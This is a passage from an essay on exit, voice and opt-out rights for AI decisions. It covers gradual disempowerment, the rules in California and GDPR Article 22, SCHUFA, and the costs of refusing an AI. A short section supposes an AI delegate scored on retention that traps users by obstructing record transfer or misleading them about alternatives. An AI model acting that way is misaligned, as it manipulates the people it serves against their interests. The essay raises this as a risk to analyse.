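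On this view, decision-makers respond when leaving is very easy, because threats to leave are credible, and when it is very hard, because people turn to collective voice. They respond less in the middle, where leaving is too hard to threaten but still possible enough to make a campaign seem unnecessary. Leonard Schoppa's work on policy change in Japan, which Gehlbach cites, described such a U-shaped curve, with reform likely when exit is either small or large. The ChatGPT users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were close to the end where leaving is very hard. A clinic where patients can see a human doctor after a three-month wait might fall in the middle. Few patients could credibly threaten to take that option, but having it would make demanding a better one less urgent.

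The disagreement between this view and the game is partly about what counts as exit. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* counts voting against a government as exit, because the voter withdraws her loyalty, while Hirschman would have called it voice. A collective threat to vote a government out therefore fits the game well enough. The game doesn't cover protests that succeed by giving the government new information, because the ruler in the basic game already knows everything relevant. The objection is strongest where rulers are poorly informed and share some interests with the people they rule.

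### Who loses when people leave an AI?

The ruler in the game makes the decision, keeps the benefit and bears the loss when the citizen leaves. With an AI delegate, different parties may have these roles.

An AI system has no income to lose, so a departure affects its behavior only if its training or instructions make it do so, for example by scoring the system on how many people stay. An operator could deliberately create dependence in this way, but it might then be easier for the system to make leaving worse for people than to treat them better. In the game, a dependent ruler that lowers *E* from 0.3 to −0.3 raises its own payoff from 1.5 to 2.5. An AI system could do something similar by making records hard to transfer, or by persuading people that the alternatives are worse than they are. A score that counted only departures would not distinguish such a system from one that people were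 glad to keep.

A firm does lose money when a customer leaves. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* includes a version of the game about taxes on investors, and the same calculation works for a subscription. Suppose an AI company raises its monthly fee from $20 to $30, and a customer will leave after one month unless the company reverses the increase. Keeping the increase brings in $30 once. Reversing it brings in $20 a month, and if the company values each month's income at 90% of the previous month's, that income is worth $200 in total. If serving her costs nothing, the company should keep the increase only if it values next month's income at less than a third of this month's. By this measure, ordinary businesses depend heavily on repeat customers, provided that a new customer doesn't replace the one who left.

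One person's threat to leave carries less weight when a decision applies to everyone at once. If dropping human review raises a clinic's profit on each prescription renewal from $1 to $2, the clinic would have to lose more than half its renewals before the change reduced its total profit. One patient's threat to leave is therefore no reason to reverse it. Many patients leaving together can have leverage that none of them has alone, because the clinic may depend on their combined business.

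The person affected by an AI decision is often not the customer. Employers pay for hiring software, so when an applicant refuses AI screening, the software company loses nothing and the employer loses one candidate among many. A patient may have little power over the company that supplies her hospital's AI, but the hospital has a lot because it can cancel a large contract. She would do better to take her demand to the hospital, if it has reason to fear losing her.

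### States that no longer need their people

Citizens can rarely leave a state easily, but states have depended heavily on them to work, pay taxes, staff government offices and fight. This dependence gives citizens a less visible form of influence than elections do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the dependence has done much to keep states responsive, and that AI could end it without any sudden seizure of power.

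They argue that if AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI profits, and a government will lose less by neglecting its citizens' education or rights. They also point to the police and the army, whose members can refuse orders and may withdraw their support from a government that mistreats the population they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* extends the argument to strikes, which work by causing economic losses and would lose their power if production barely fell when workers walked out.

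Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with *rentier states*, which live largely on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises a large literature that associates oil with autocracy, weak bureaucracies and civil conflict. In the game, oil revenue reduces *L*, so the government can take more from citizens without worrying about their reaction. The effect depends on the share of revenue that comes from oil, because a country can have a lot of oil and still rely mostly on its taxpayers. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) proposes watching the same kind of share for AI. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

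Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying the money out to everybody, would give the state economic leverage over its people. It would also lower *E* in the game, because a person who lives on a state payment may lose it if she leaves or falls out of favour. Automation could then remove both conditions for influence at once. A payment that officials could not withdraw, and that people kept when they moved abroad, would avoid much of this fall in *E*.

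The strength of the argument depends partly on whether rulers' dependence on ordinary people produced democracy. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the evidence on why rulers shared power. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars, when governments needed mass armies. Industry needed educated workers, although the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and no single factory owner gained much from it. Mobile capital limited how heavily a democratic majority could tax the rich, which made democracy less frightening to them. The review finds little support for the theory that rulers gave in because ordinary people had guns. This is decent evidence that rulers' needs mattered, but much of it shows only that events coincided.

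The evidence from oil states is also less gloomy than the comparison suggests. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States all remained democracies after their oil money arrived, which *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* attributes to their already entrenched democratic institutions. The oil curse may therefore mainly prevent democracies from emerging. Results also differ widely among autocracies. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. They cite the explanation that credible threats of revolt pushed some rulers to build welfare states. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman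 live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

The comparison with oil may also understate how much leverage people could lose to AI. Oil replaces tax revenue, but an oil state still needs soldiers, clerks and police officers, and Norway also taxes its workers. AI might replace all of these people. The threat of revolt seems to have helped Omanis, but it would matter less to a government with automated security forces.

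### Votes, capital and new allies

The best reason to doubt the argument is that politicians need votes as well as money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, replies to fears of gradual disempowerment that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The game supports this reply, since *L* includes whatever political support a government needs to stay in office. A prime minister whose government was funded entirely by AI companies would still face the next election. The disagreement is about whether elections can still constrain a government once the state no longer needs people for anything else. Kulveit and colleagues fear that voting would continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians. Nobody has seen a democracy in that position, and Norway is only a partial comparison.

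Another criticism accepts that most people might lose influence but denies that everybody would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people would still own the capital that AI makes productive and could tax whatever AI systems earned. If AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how heads of government and of AI companies would lose control. The notes give a reasoned guess that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if this is right, a person who owns no capital and cannot argue with the AI that decides her case could still lose influence. The game predicts that a state can ignore her while it listens to owners who can move their assets abroad.

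A decision-maker can also come to depend on a different group. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) describes how autocrats who rely on party officials and army officers can use a new source of wealth to recruit other allies. China's government has promoted AI firms that follow Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If the new firms owe their success to Xi, they could make him less dependent on the old elite, although Kaire says we don't yet know how far this will go.

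Kaire's main research also gives a reason not to rely too simply on exit. Repression increased in about half of autocracies after the economy opened, although many people had expected liberalisation to weaken dictators by making citizens less dependent on the state for jobs and credit. Kaire's explanation is that strong insiders felt threatened, and the ruler kept them loyal by cracking down on outsiders. The ruler responded to the people they depended on, much as the game predicts, but did so by harming other people, which a game with a single citizen cannot show.

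Tax proposals from 2026 try to protect the state's revenue, which is different from preserving its dependence on citizens. Irwin and colleagues recommend a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill for use. Only final consumers would pay the tax, so the state would still need people with money to spend. But if that money came mostly from state payments, the government would be taxing back its own spending. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the erosion of revenue linked to labour among the reasons for AI taxes, and the risk that companies will relocate among the reasons against. Companies that can relocate can credibly threaten to leave, so if a state came to depend on them for most of its revenue, they would have the influence that taxpayers had lost.

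Critics and supporters of the disempowerment argument disagree about when to act. The notes on *Gradual Disempowerment* suggest dealing with the problems as they appear, since a slow process gives people time to understand it, possibly with AI's help. The game gives a reason to act earlier, because a ruler's promise to people is reliable only while the ruler depends on them. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* uses this to explain some democratic institutions. The ruler needed investment from people who would not trust it to keep its word once it needed them less, so it accepted lasting limits on its power. If AI is going to reduce the value of people's work, they can probably get better terms before that happens. Irwin and colleagues likewise want their tax in place before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. However, rules made early may fit the problem badly.

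### A ruler that wants to take

The game assumes that the ruler gains by taking the benefit and knows what it is doing. Hirschman described a different case, in which quality declines by accident and the managers would want to fix it if they knew. A well-meaning AI delegate that has made a mistake is closer to this second case, and it might correct the decision even for someone who can't credibly threaten to leave.

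The outcome of the game also doesn't depend on whether the citizen deserves what she lost. Suppose an AI delegate that allocates hospital appointments stops letting wealthy patients jump the queue. They threaten to go to another hospital, and this one depends on their money. All the conditions for giving way are met, so the wealthy patients get their priority back, and the poorer patients, who have nowhere else to go, wait longer.

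A delegate might also withhold something for the person's own good. Suppose it correctly judges that a drug is damaging a patient's kidneys and declines to renew it, and she threatens to go to a clinic that will prescribe it. A delegate built only to keep its patients will renew the prescription. One built to protect her health has a harder choice, since she may get the drug elsewhere with nobody monitoring her kidneys. Her threat puts the same pressure on the delegate whether it is right or wrong. That helps her when the delegate is wrong and she cannot prove it, but in this case it could lead to the loss of a kidney.

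## How legal rights to opt out of automated decisions work

Legal rights can help people who have little bargaining power because a decision-maker would lose nothing if they left. Several jurisdictions let people refuse certain automated decisions, or at least have a human review them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) contain some of the most detailed rules. They apply to technology that uses personal information to replace human decision-making, or to "substantially replace" it, which means that the business acts on the output without real human involvement.

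The rights cover only *significant decisions*, which are those that provide or deny a person financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. They don't cover advertising. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already automate significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

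The rules apply only to "businesses", which excludes government bodies and many non-profits, so they do not apply to a public benefits office. The underlying Act also leaves out much of the medical and financial data that other privacy laws govern.

### One applicant's opt-out

Suppose a woman applies in March 2027 to rent an apartment from a large property company whose software accepts or rejects applicants without human review.

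Under section 7220 of the regulations, the company must give her a notice by the time it collects the data the software will use. The notice must explain in plain language what the company will use the software to decide, and a phrase like "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also describe which kinds of personal information affect the output, how the company uses that output, how she can opt out, and how the company will decide her application if she does. The company may leave out trade secrets.

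To opt out, she follows a link in the notice to a form. Section 7221 requires the company to offer at least two ways of making the request, with few steps, and a cookie banner is not enough. The company can't require her to open an account or to give more information than it needs to find her application. She doesn't have to give a reason, just as the patient in *Re T* didn't have to defend her refusal of treatment. If the right applies, the company may turn her down only if it has a reasonable, documented belief that the request is fraudulent. She can also authorise somebody else to send the request, so a tenants' association could presumably opt out on behalf of all its members who give it signed permission.

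The effect of an opt-out request depends on when the applicant makes it. If the software hasn't started processing her application, the company must not let it start. If it has, the company must stop the processing as soon as feasible and within 15 business days, and must tell its contractors to do the same. A request sent on Monday 1 March might not take effect until 22 March. By then the software may have rejected her, and section 7221 does not require the company to reopen a decision already made.

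The alternative process for people who opt out is the least regulated part of the system. The company has to tell them what the process is, but the rules set no deadline for completing it and no standard of quality. The company may not retaliate against them for opting out, but it would be hard to prove that a slow queue for manual applications was retaliation rather than a staff shortage.

If the company ignores her request, she can file a complaint with the California Privacy Protection Agency. She has to identify the company, set out the facts, supply any evidence she has, sign under penalty of perjury and let the agency discuss the complaint with the company. The agency must tell her in writing what it has done, if anything, and why. She normally cannot sue the company, because the Act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. Her right to opt out without an argument therefore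 depends on the agency being willing to take up a complaint that she has to support with facts.

### When an appeal replaces the opt-out

A business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must consider whatever the person appealing sends in. The business alone chooses whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal.

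| | Opt-out | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| When she can use it | Before or during the automated processing | After the decision |
| What happens meanwhile | The software must not start, or must stop within 15 business days | The software's decision can stand |
| What she has to show | Nothing | Nothing formally, but the reviewer needs a reason to change the result |
| Deadline for a human answer | None | 45 days, or 90 if the company explains the delay |

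This exception replaces exit (opting out) with voice (appealing). An appeal works well when the software has made a mistake the applicant can point to, such as putting somebody else's eviction on her record. It works much less well when the facts are right but the software has drawn a bad conclusion from them that neither she nor the reviewer can trace. She can still ask for a person to review the decision, since the rules don't require her to give reasons. But the reviewer then has an unexplained score and no argument against it, and will probably leave the decision alone.

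Suppose tenant-screening software rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants, including 60 who would have been good tenants. In 20 of those 60 cases it relied on a false record that the applicant can disprove, and in the other 40 it made a bad inference from true facts. If all 300 appeal to a reviewer who corrects proven errors and otherwise defers to the score, the 20 get their apartments and the 40 don't. If all 1,000 applicants instead opt out at the start, a human decides every case, and might turn away fewer good tenants than the software did, say 30, or more, say 90.

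An appeal does have advantages over an opt-out. The applicant can see the result before deciding whether to appeal, whereas she has to opt out before she knows it. She also gets a deadline and a reviewer with defined duties. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, American job seekers valued a right to re-review slightly more than a human decision from the outset. Companies also have a reason to prefer appeals, because only disappointed applicants file them. If one person in 20 uses whichever right is available, the property company would have to make 50 decisions by hand under an opt-out but review only 15 under an appeal.

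The 45-day limit is long for the rental market. An appeal filed on 1 March could go unanswered until 15 April, or 30 May with an extension, and the company can let the apartment to somebody else in the meantime. The same time limits apply if she asks how the software reached its result. The company must then explain the logic well enough for her to understand how the software processed her information, again without revealing trade secrets. It would help her to get this explanation before appealing, but the rules don't stop the company from letting the apartment while she waits.

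Earlier American policy treated the two rights as complements. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had no legal force, recommended that people be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate" and also to reach a person who could quickly fix problems.

### Hiring, admissions and shifts

Two further exceptions can leave people with neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The first covers hiring and admissions decisions, if the employer or college uses the software solely to assess how well people would perform in the job or course. The second covers software that an employer uses solely to assign work or set pay. In both cases the software must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.

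Section 7221 sets no minimum accuracy and designates no outside body to test whether the software works. The employer is the first to judge whether it does, and a rejected applicant is poorly placed to challenge that judgment because she sees only her own result. She still has the right to an explanation afterwards and to a notice, which must identify the exception the employer relies on.

The exceptions do not cover promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. A warehouse worker may therefore be unable to refuse software that assigns her shifts, but she can refuse to let software decide whether to fire her, unless her employer offers a human appeal. Students similarly keep the right to opt out of automated decisions about expulsions and diplomas. The definition of performance also excludes an applicant's interest in joining a union and her whereabouts off duty, so an employer whose software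 screened for either could not rely on the hiring exception.

There is a reasonable case for exempting hiring. A large employer may receive thousands of applications for one post, and if a few hundred applicants opted out, it would have to compare people assessed by a human with people scored by software. But the same difficulty arises with apartment applications, where people can still opt out. The exemption also removes the right to a human evaluator in hiring, the setting where Wang and colleagues measured how much people want one.

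### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Unlike California's rules, it binds public authorities as well as companies. Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations:

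- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision is based on contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are forms of voice. She can prevent the automated decision only under the consent exception, by refusing consent. If a lender can show that automation is necessary for the contract, she gets roughly the same protection as the Californian appeal would give her.

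Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or merely lets people object to them. European data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, although it appears in the chapter on individual rights and uses the word "right", which suggests that it applies only when somebody invokes it. If the article only let people object, a company could automate every decision and deal with the few people who complained. Under a prohibition, the company must satisfy one of the three exceptions before it decides anything, so the article also protects people who don't know about it.

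The Court of Justice of the European Union took the second view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information because it regarded the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

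The Court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. Treating the score only as preparation would have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic to the applicant and the bank might not have been able to. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

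The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having a human make the final decision. The Court did not settle how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 draws strongly on it, but the answer is less obvious for a bank that departs from it in a fifth of cases. The ruling also did not necessarily require SCHUFA to stop scoring, because the Court left it to the German judges to examine whether national law validly authorised the practice.

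A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), strengthened people's ability to argue with automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation can help even someone who could never follow the full calculation. If she learns that a higher income would have changed the result, she can correct a wrong income figure or try to raise her income, although she still won't know whether income ought to count that much.

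### The attempt to rewrite it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the Commission's explanation in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), it wanted to state that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". It also wanted to clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

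AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the change as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording may matter less than these criticisms suggest, because "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" permit the same decisions when the conditions are the same. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so the wording could still affect close cases.

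The change to the contract exception is more important. On a strict reading of "necessary", a bank that could have a clerk assess a loan application has trouble showing it needs to automate the decision. Under the Commission's version, having a clerk available would no longer count against the bank. Most lenders, insurers and online sellers deal with people through contracts, so many could have automated their decisions without consent, and customers would have been left with the right to contest the outcome.

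Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council, resisted the rewrite of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council's February 2026 draft deleted it. The issue doesn't seem to have returned. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a progress note from June, lists questions for governments to settle about trade secrets, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, but none about automated decisions. It also records complaints from many governments that the Commission offered no impact assessment, especially for GDPR changes that could affect fundamental rights.

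The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that talks with the European Parliament could begin only once the Parliament had settled its own position. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores members of the Parliament on privacy, counts more than 1,000 amendments, and the Parliament could still revive the Commission's version. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 continues to apply in its original form, with the SCHUFA judgment as the leading interpretation.

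### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which do much of what the Commission later proposed. Companies and public bodies may now make most significant decisions by solely automated means without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For most other decisions, people can contest the result afterwards but have no right to opt out of automation beforehand.

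China's Personal Information Protection Law goes further on paper. Article 24 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and refuse to have the decision made solely by automated means. It has no exception for contracts or consent. It also requires companies that use automation for marketing to offer either an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics or an easy way to decline, and it bans unreasonable differences in price. But it doesn't specify who decides after a refusal, or how soon.

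South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act specifies more clearly what an organisation must do after a refusal. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 has allowed people to refuse a decision made about them by a fully automated system, including an AI system, if the decision significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then either not apply the decision or take other necessary steps, such as having a human process the case again, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. People in South Korea can therefore refuse after seeing the result, which the Californian opt-out doesn't allow.

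The right to refuse has broad exceptions. It does not apply where the organisation processes the data on the basis of the person's consent, a contract with her or a specific law, and the article excludes automatic decisions by administrative agencies. A bank customer who ticked a consent box when she opened her account may have lost the right to refuse without noticing, though she can still ask for an explanation. In the EU, people who consent still have a right to human intervention.

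All these laws let people refuse automated decisions that an organisation has no particular need to automate, but offer a review or an explanation instead where it has built its business on automation. The organisation's costs are a fair consideration, as they were for hospitals that would have to provide a parallel service without AI. But this means that people are most likely to have to argue against a decision, because they can't opt out of it, when they deal with the organisations that rely most heavily on automation.

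### The case for a good machine instead

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that the law should not create a general right of this kind at all. Huq is mainly concerned with decisions by the state, such as those on welfare and bail, and considers four possible justifications:

1. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
2. People might have an interest in taking part in the decision and hearing reasons for it.
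3. Machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned, or fail to treat people as individuals.
4. Automated decisions might harm people other than those they directly concern.

Huq finds that none of them supports a general right. The first depends on the facts, and machines are often more accurate than people. The others are weakened because human officials also decide without hearing people, give reasons that aren't their real ones, and rely on generalisations. A landlord who distrusts young men judges them by a generalisation, just as software does when it has learned the same pattern from data, and the software is easier to test.

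Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and would address due process, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, if software gives each of 100 tenants a 20% chance of missing the rent, about 20 of them should miss it. An auditor can check this without understanding how the software works. If only 10 of every 100 tenants with that score in one neighbourhood miss the rent, the software overstates their risk.

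This suits people who can't follow an AI's reasoning, because a regulator could enforce the standard for them without their having to find a flaw. But calibration alone guarantees very little. If 12% of tenants miss the rent, software that gives everyone a score of 12% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling tenants apart. Testing calibration also requires a record of outcomes, and a landlord never learns whether rejected applicants would have paid. And because calibration is measured across groups, an applicant with an unusual history can receive a badly wrong score from a system that passes every audit.

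A good audit also doesn't address the concerns of people who want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy, as many of the job seekers apparently did. The law could require well-calibrated software and still let people decline it. The cost of doing so would depend on how many people opted out.

### How human the alternative has to be

All of these rights depend on people being able to tell a human decision from an automated one, but many decisions fall in between. For example, software ranks the applicants and a manager picks from the top ten, or a clerk reads an AI-written summary and approves its recommendation.

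The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered some of these cases, because it included technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making, for example by supplying a key factor in it. The final rules dropped that language. They don't cover a decision if a human knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

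The change drew complaints from both sides, which the California Privacy Protection Agency answers in *FSOR Appendix B*. Some commenters wanted the rules to apply only to fully automated systems and called the test of human involvement vague. Others warned that businesses could avoid the rules by adding a token human reviewer, as they said employers had already done under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. They pointed to *automation bias*, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output, and asked the agency to guarantee reviewers a certain amount of time and resources. The agency replied that requiring reviewers to analyse the output already requires them to spend the necessary time on it, and that a business can't simply declare itself exempt.

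That reply correctly states what the rule requires, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out that a reviewer had stopped analysing. The tenant can't tell, because she receives only a rejection, which reads the same whether somebody spent 20 minutes on her file or two seconds.

The definition also affects what she gets by opting out. The same software appears to fall outside the rules once a qualified human reviews its output. If so, the property company could honour her opt-out by running her application through the same program and having an employee study the score before deciding. A person would then be involved in the decision, but the score might still influence it.

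The SCHUFA test instead depends on how strongly the final decision relies on the score. A decision can therefore count as automated even if a diligent employee reviews each case but always ends up agreeing with the software, whereas the Californian test would probably treat that review as sufficient human involvement. Britain's 2025 Act falls between the two. Its test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", taking into account how far profiling produced the decision, but it leaves the meaning of "meaningful" largely to regulators and later regulations.

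None of these tests works well when the AI reasons better than the reviewer. A conscientious employee who can't fault the software's reasoning has good grounds to agree with it nearly every time, so her record will look the same as that of a colleague who never reads the files. A company could tell the two apart by occasionally adding applications with deliberately wrong scores to the queue, as long as a careful human could catch the errors. If both employees approved even those scores, the applicants who had asked for a person would in effect have received the software's decision.

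## The costs that make an opt-out real or nominal

The same legal right to refuse an AI decision can be much harder for one person to use than for another. One person might spend ten minutes on a form, while another loses a day's pay, waits three months and gets a worse decision. The burden of opting out has at least six parts: finding out about the right, effort and delay, penalties, damaged relationships, a worse fallback, and the loss of any benefit the AI's decision would have brought.

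### What a person pays for refusing

A person can't refuse an AI decision until she learns that an AI is making it, that she can turn it down, and what she would get instead. California's rules require a notice covering all these points, but it helps only people who read it. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, the ethicist Kane (2026) observes that most internet users don't read a new app's terms. Kane looks instead to informed consent in research on human subjects, where participants hear about a study's aims, procedures and risks and can nearly always withdraw later. Even there, researchers who use AI to predict mental health from phone data may be unable to explain how it reaches its conclusions. A patient who wants to compare an AI with a doctor also needs to know how often each is right, and the hospital may never have measured the doctor's accuracy.

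Effort and delay can stop people from opting out even when they know they want to. In Rotherham, in northern England, an AI receptionist called EMMA takes calls from doctors' patients but cannot reliably understand Yorkshire accents. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026), which draws on complaints to the local patients' watchdog, reports that some patients now go to the surgery in person instead. Landymore's *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (2026) reports that others skip the doctor altogether. The complaints don't show how many people gave up, but the trip is much harder for someone who can't walk far or leave work than for someone who lives nearby.

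An opt-out can become nominal even if no single obstacle is large. Suppose 100 patients would rather have a human decision. If half never hear about the right, half of the rest abandon the form, and half of those who finish it can't wait for an appointment, only 12 or 13 get a human decision.

A penalty is a disadvantage that the decision-maker imposes on people because they refused, such as a surcharge or a place at the back of the queue. Refusers can face a similar disadvantage even when nobody wants to punish them. Suppose 2% of a lender's customers who accept automated scoring later default, and 6% of those who refuse it do, because people with bad records have more reason to refuse. A lender that charges refusers more is pricing the risk accurately. But a customer with a clean record who refuses on principle then pays for the others' defaults. She may accept the scoring next time, and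 the remaining refusers will look even riskier as a group. A ban on retaliation therefore needs to stop lenders from treating refusal as evidence of risk.

Relationships can make opting out harder in a way that doesn't show on any form. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), a patient writes in a letter about agreeing to an AI scribe, software that records a visit and helps write the notes. The patient's own doctor had asked, and the patient felt "a little freaked out" only in hindsight. The patient doesn't explain why they agreed, but many people would find it awkward to refuse a doctor they like and will need again. The ChatGPT users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o stood to lose the AI itself as a companion. And as Kane points out, people who give up smartphones to protect their privacy may lose touch with their community.

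### The same right at three prices

People can come to lose more by opting out even if the law doesn't change, because the AI gets better or the fallback gets worse. Suppose an AI's treatment plans succeed in 80% of cases and a doctor's in 75%. A patient who refuses the AI lowers her chance of success by 5 percentage points. If the AI then improves to 95%, refusing it lowers her chance by 20 points. If doctors later slip to 65% because they rarely plan treatments themselves, the difference grows to 30 points.

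| Stage | AI's success rate | Doctor's success rate | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| After the AI improves | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| After doctors lose skill | 95% | 65% | 30 points |

When the AI improved, the refusing patient's chance of success stayed at 75%. She was no worse off than before, although other patients now had something better. When the doctors lost skill, her chance fell to 65%, even though she had kept the AI out of her treatment all along.

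How long the right to opt out stays useful to a patient depends on how much she values having a person decide. A patient who would give up 10 points for this refuses the AI at first but accepts it once it improves. One who would give up 25 points keeps refusing until the doctors get worse.

How much a person actually loses by opting out varies a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. A woman who insisted on the standard reading would therefore have about a 1 in 700 chance of having a cancer that went undetected but that AI support would have caught. That may overstate her loss, because the trial did not measure deaths or how many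 of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

A trial on written diagnostic cases found a much bigger gap. GPT-4 scored 92% alone, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Written cases are easier to automate than diagnosing real patients, but GPT-4 is also an old model by now, so a 20-point gap is plausible. The trial also suggests that access to an AI doesn't automatically make doctors as accurate as the AI. A patient who asks for a doctor with AI help may therefore get accuracy close to that of a doctor alone.

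### Which costs are fair?

Brian Barry, who had criticised Hirschman for treating exit and voice as a single choice, later sorted the costs of leaving religious and cultural groups into three kinds in *Culture and Equality* (2001). An *intrinsic* cost is part of leaving itself, so no government could remove it. If the Catholic Church excommunicates a member, she can no longer receive its sacraments. An *associative* cost comes from other people's freedom to choose their company, as when old friends stop visiting. A state could try to forbid this, but Barry thought a liberal state should not. An *external* cost is one that the group has no right to impose. Barry thought the state should step in if, for example, an employer who belongs to a church dismisses a woman for leaving it.

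A patient who refuses an AI's treatment plan gives up its higher success rate. That cost is intrinsic, because she can't have the benefit of the plan while keeping it out of her treatment. A surcharge designed to deter her from refusing is an external cost. Her family's irritation is an associative cost, and she will have to live with it. Her doctor's irritation is harder to classify. A friend is free to withdraw from someone whose choices annoy them, but a doctor has a professional duty to treat her equally well whatever she chooses, so worse care from an offended doctor is an external cost.

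The comparison with churches fails in one important respect. A church does not owe sacraments to people who have left it, but a public hospital still owes care to a patient who refuses its AI, and a benefits office still owes money to a claimant who does the same. If either sends the person away with nothing, it has imposed an external cost. A company that sells only automated prescription renewals has no such duty, and a patient who refuses its software loses only what the company was selling.

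A fee for opting out can combine a fair cost with a penalty. Suppose a clinic charges $4 for an automated renewal and $100 to see a doctor, whose time costs the clinic $60. Up to $60 of the doctor's fee covers that time, and the other $40 looks like a penalty. Waiting times can be divided in the same way. A doctor needs longer than software to read a file, so a day's wait may be unavoidable, but the clinic could avoid a three-week wait caused by seeing patients who refuse the automated renewal last.

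A useful test of any cost is whether it would remain if the decision-maker didn't mind people refusing. This test identifies the $40 and the three weeks as deterrents. It is less useful for a patient who has only $30 and can't afford the doctor even at cost. Her opt-out is nominal although nobody has treated her unfairly, and only a subsidy would make it usable. The test also misses neglect, because a decision-maker who doesn't mind refusals may still let the human service deteriorate.

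### When the fallback wears away

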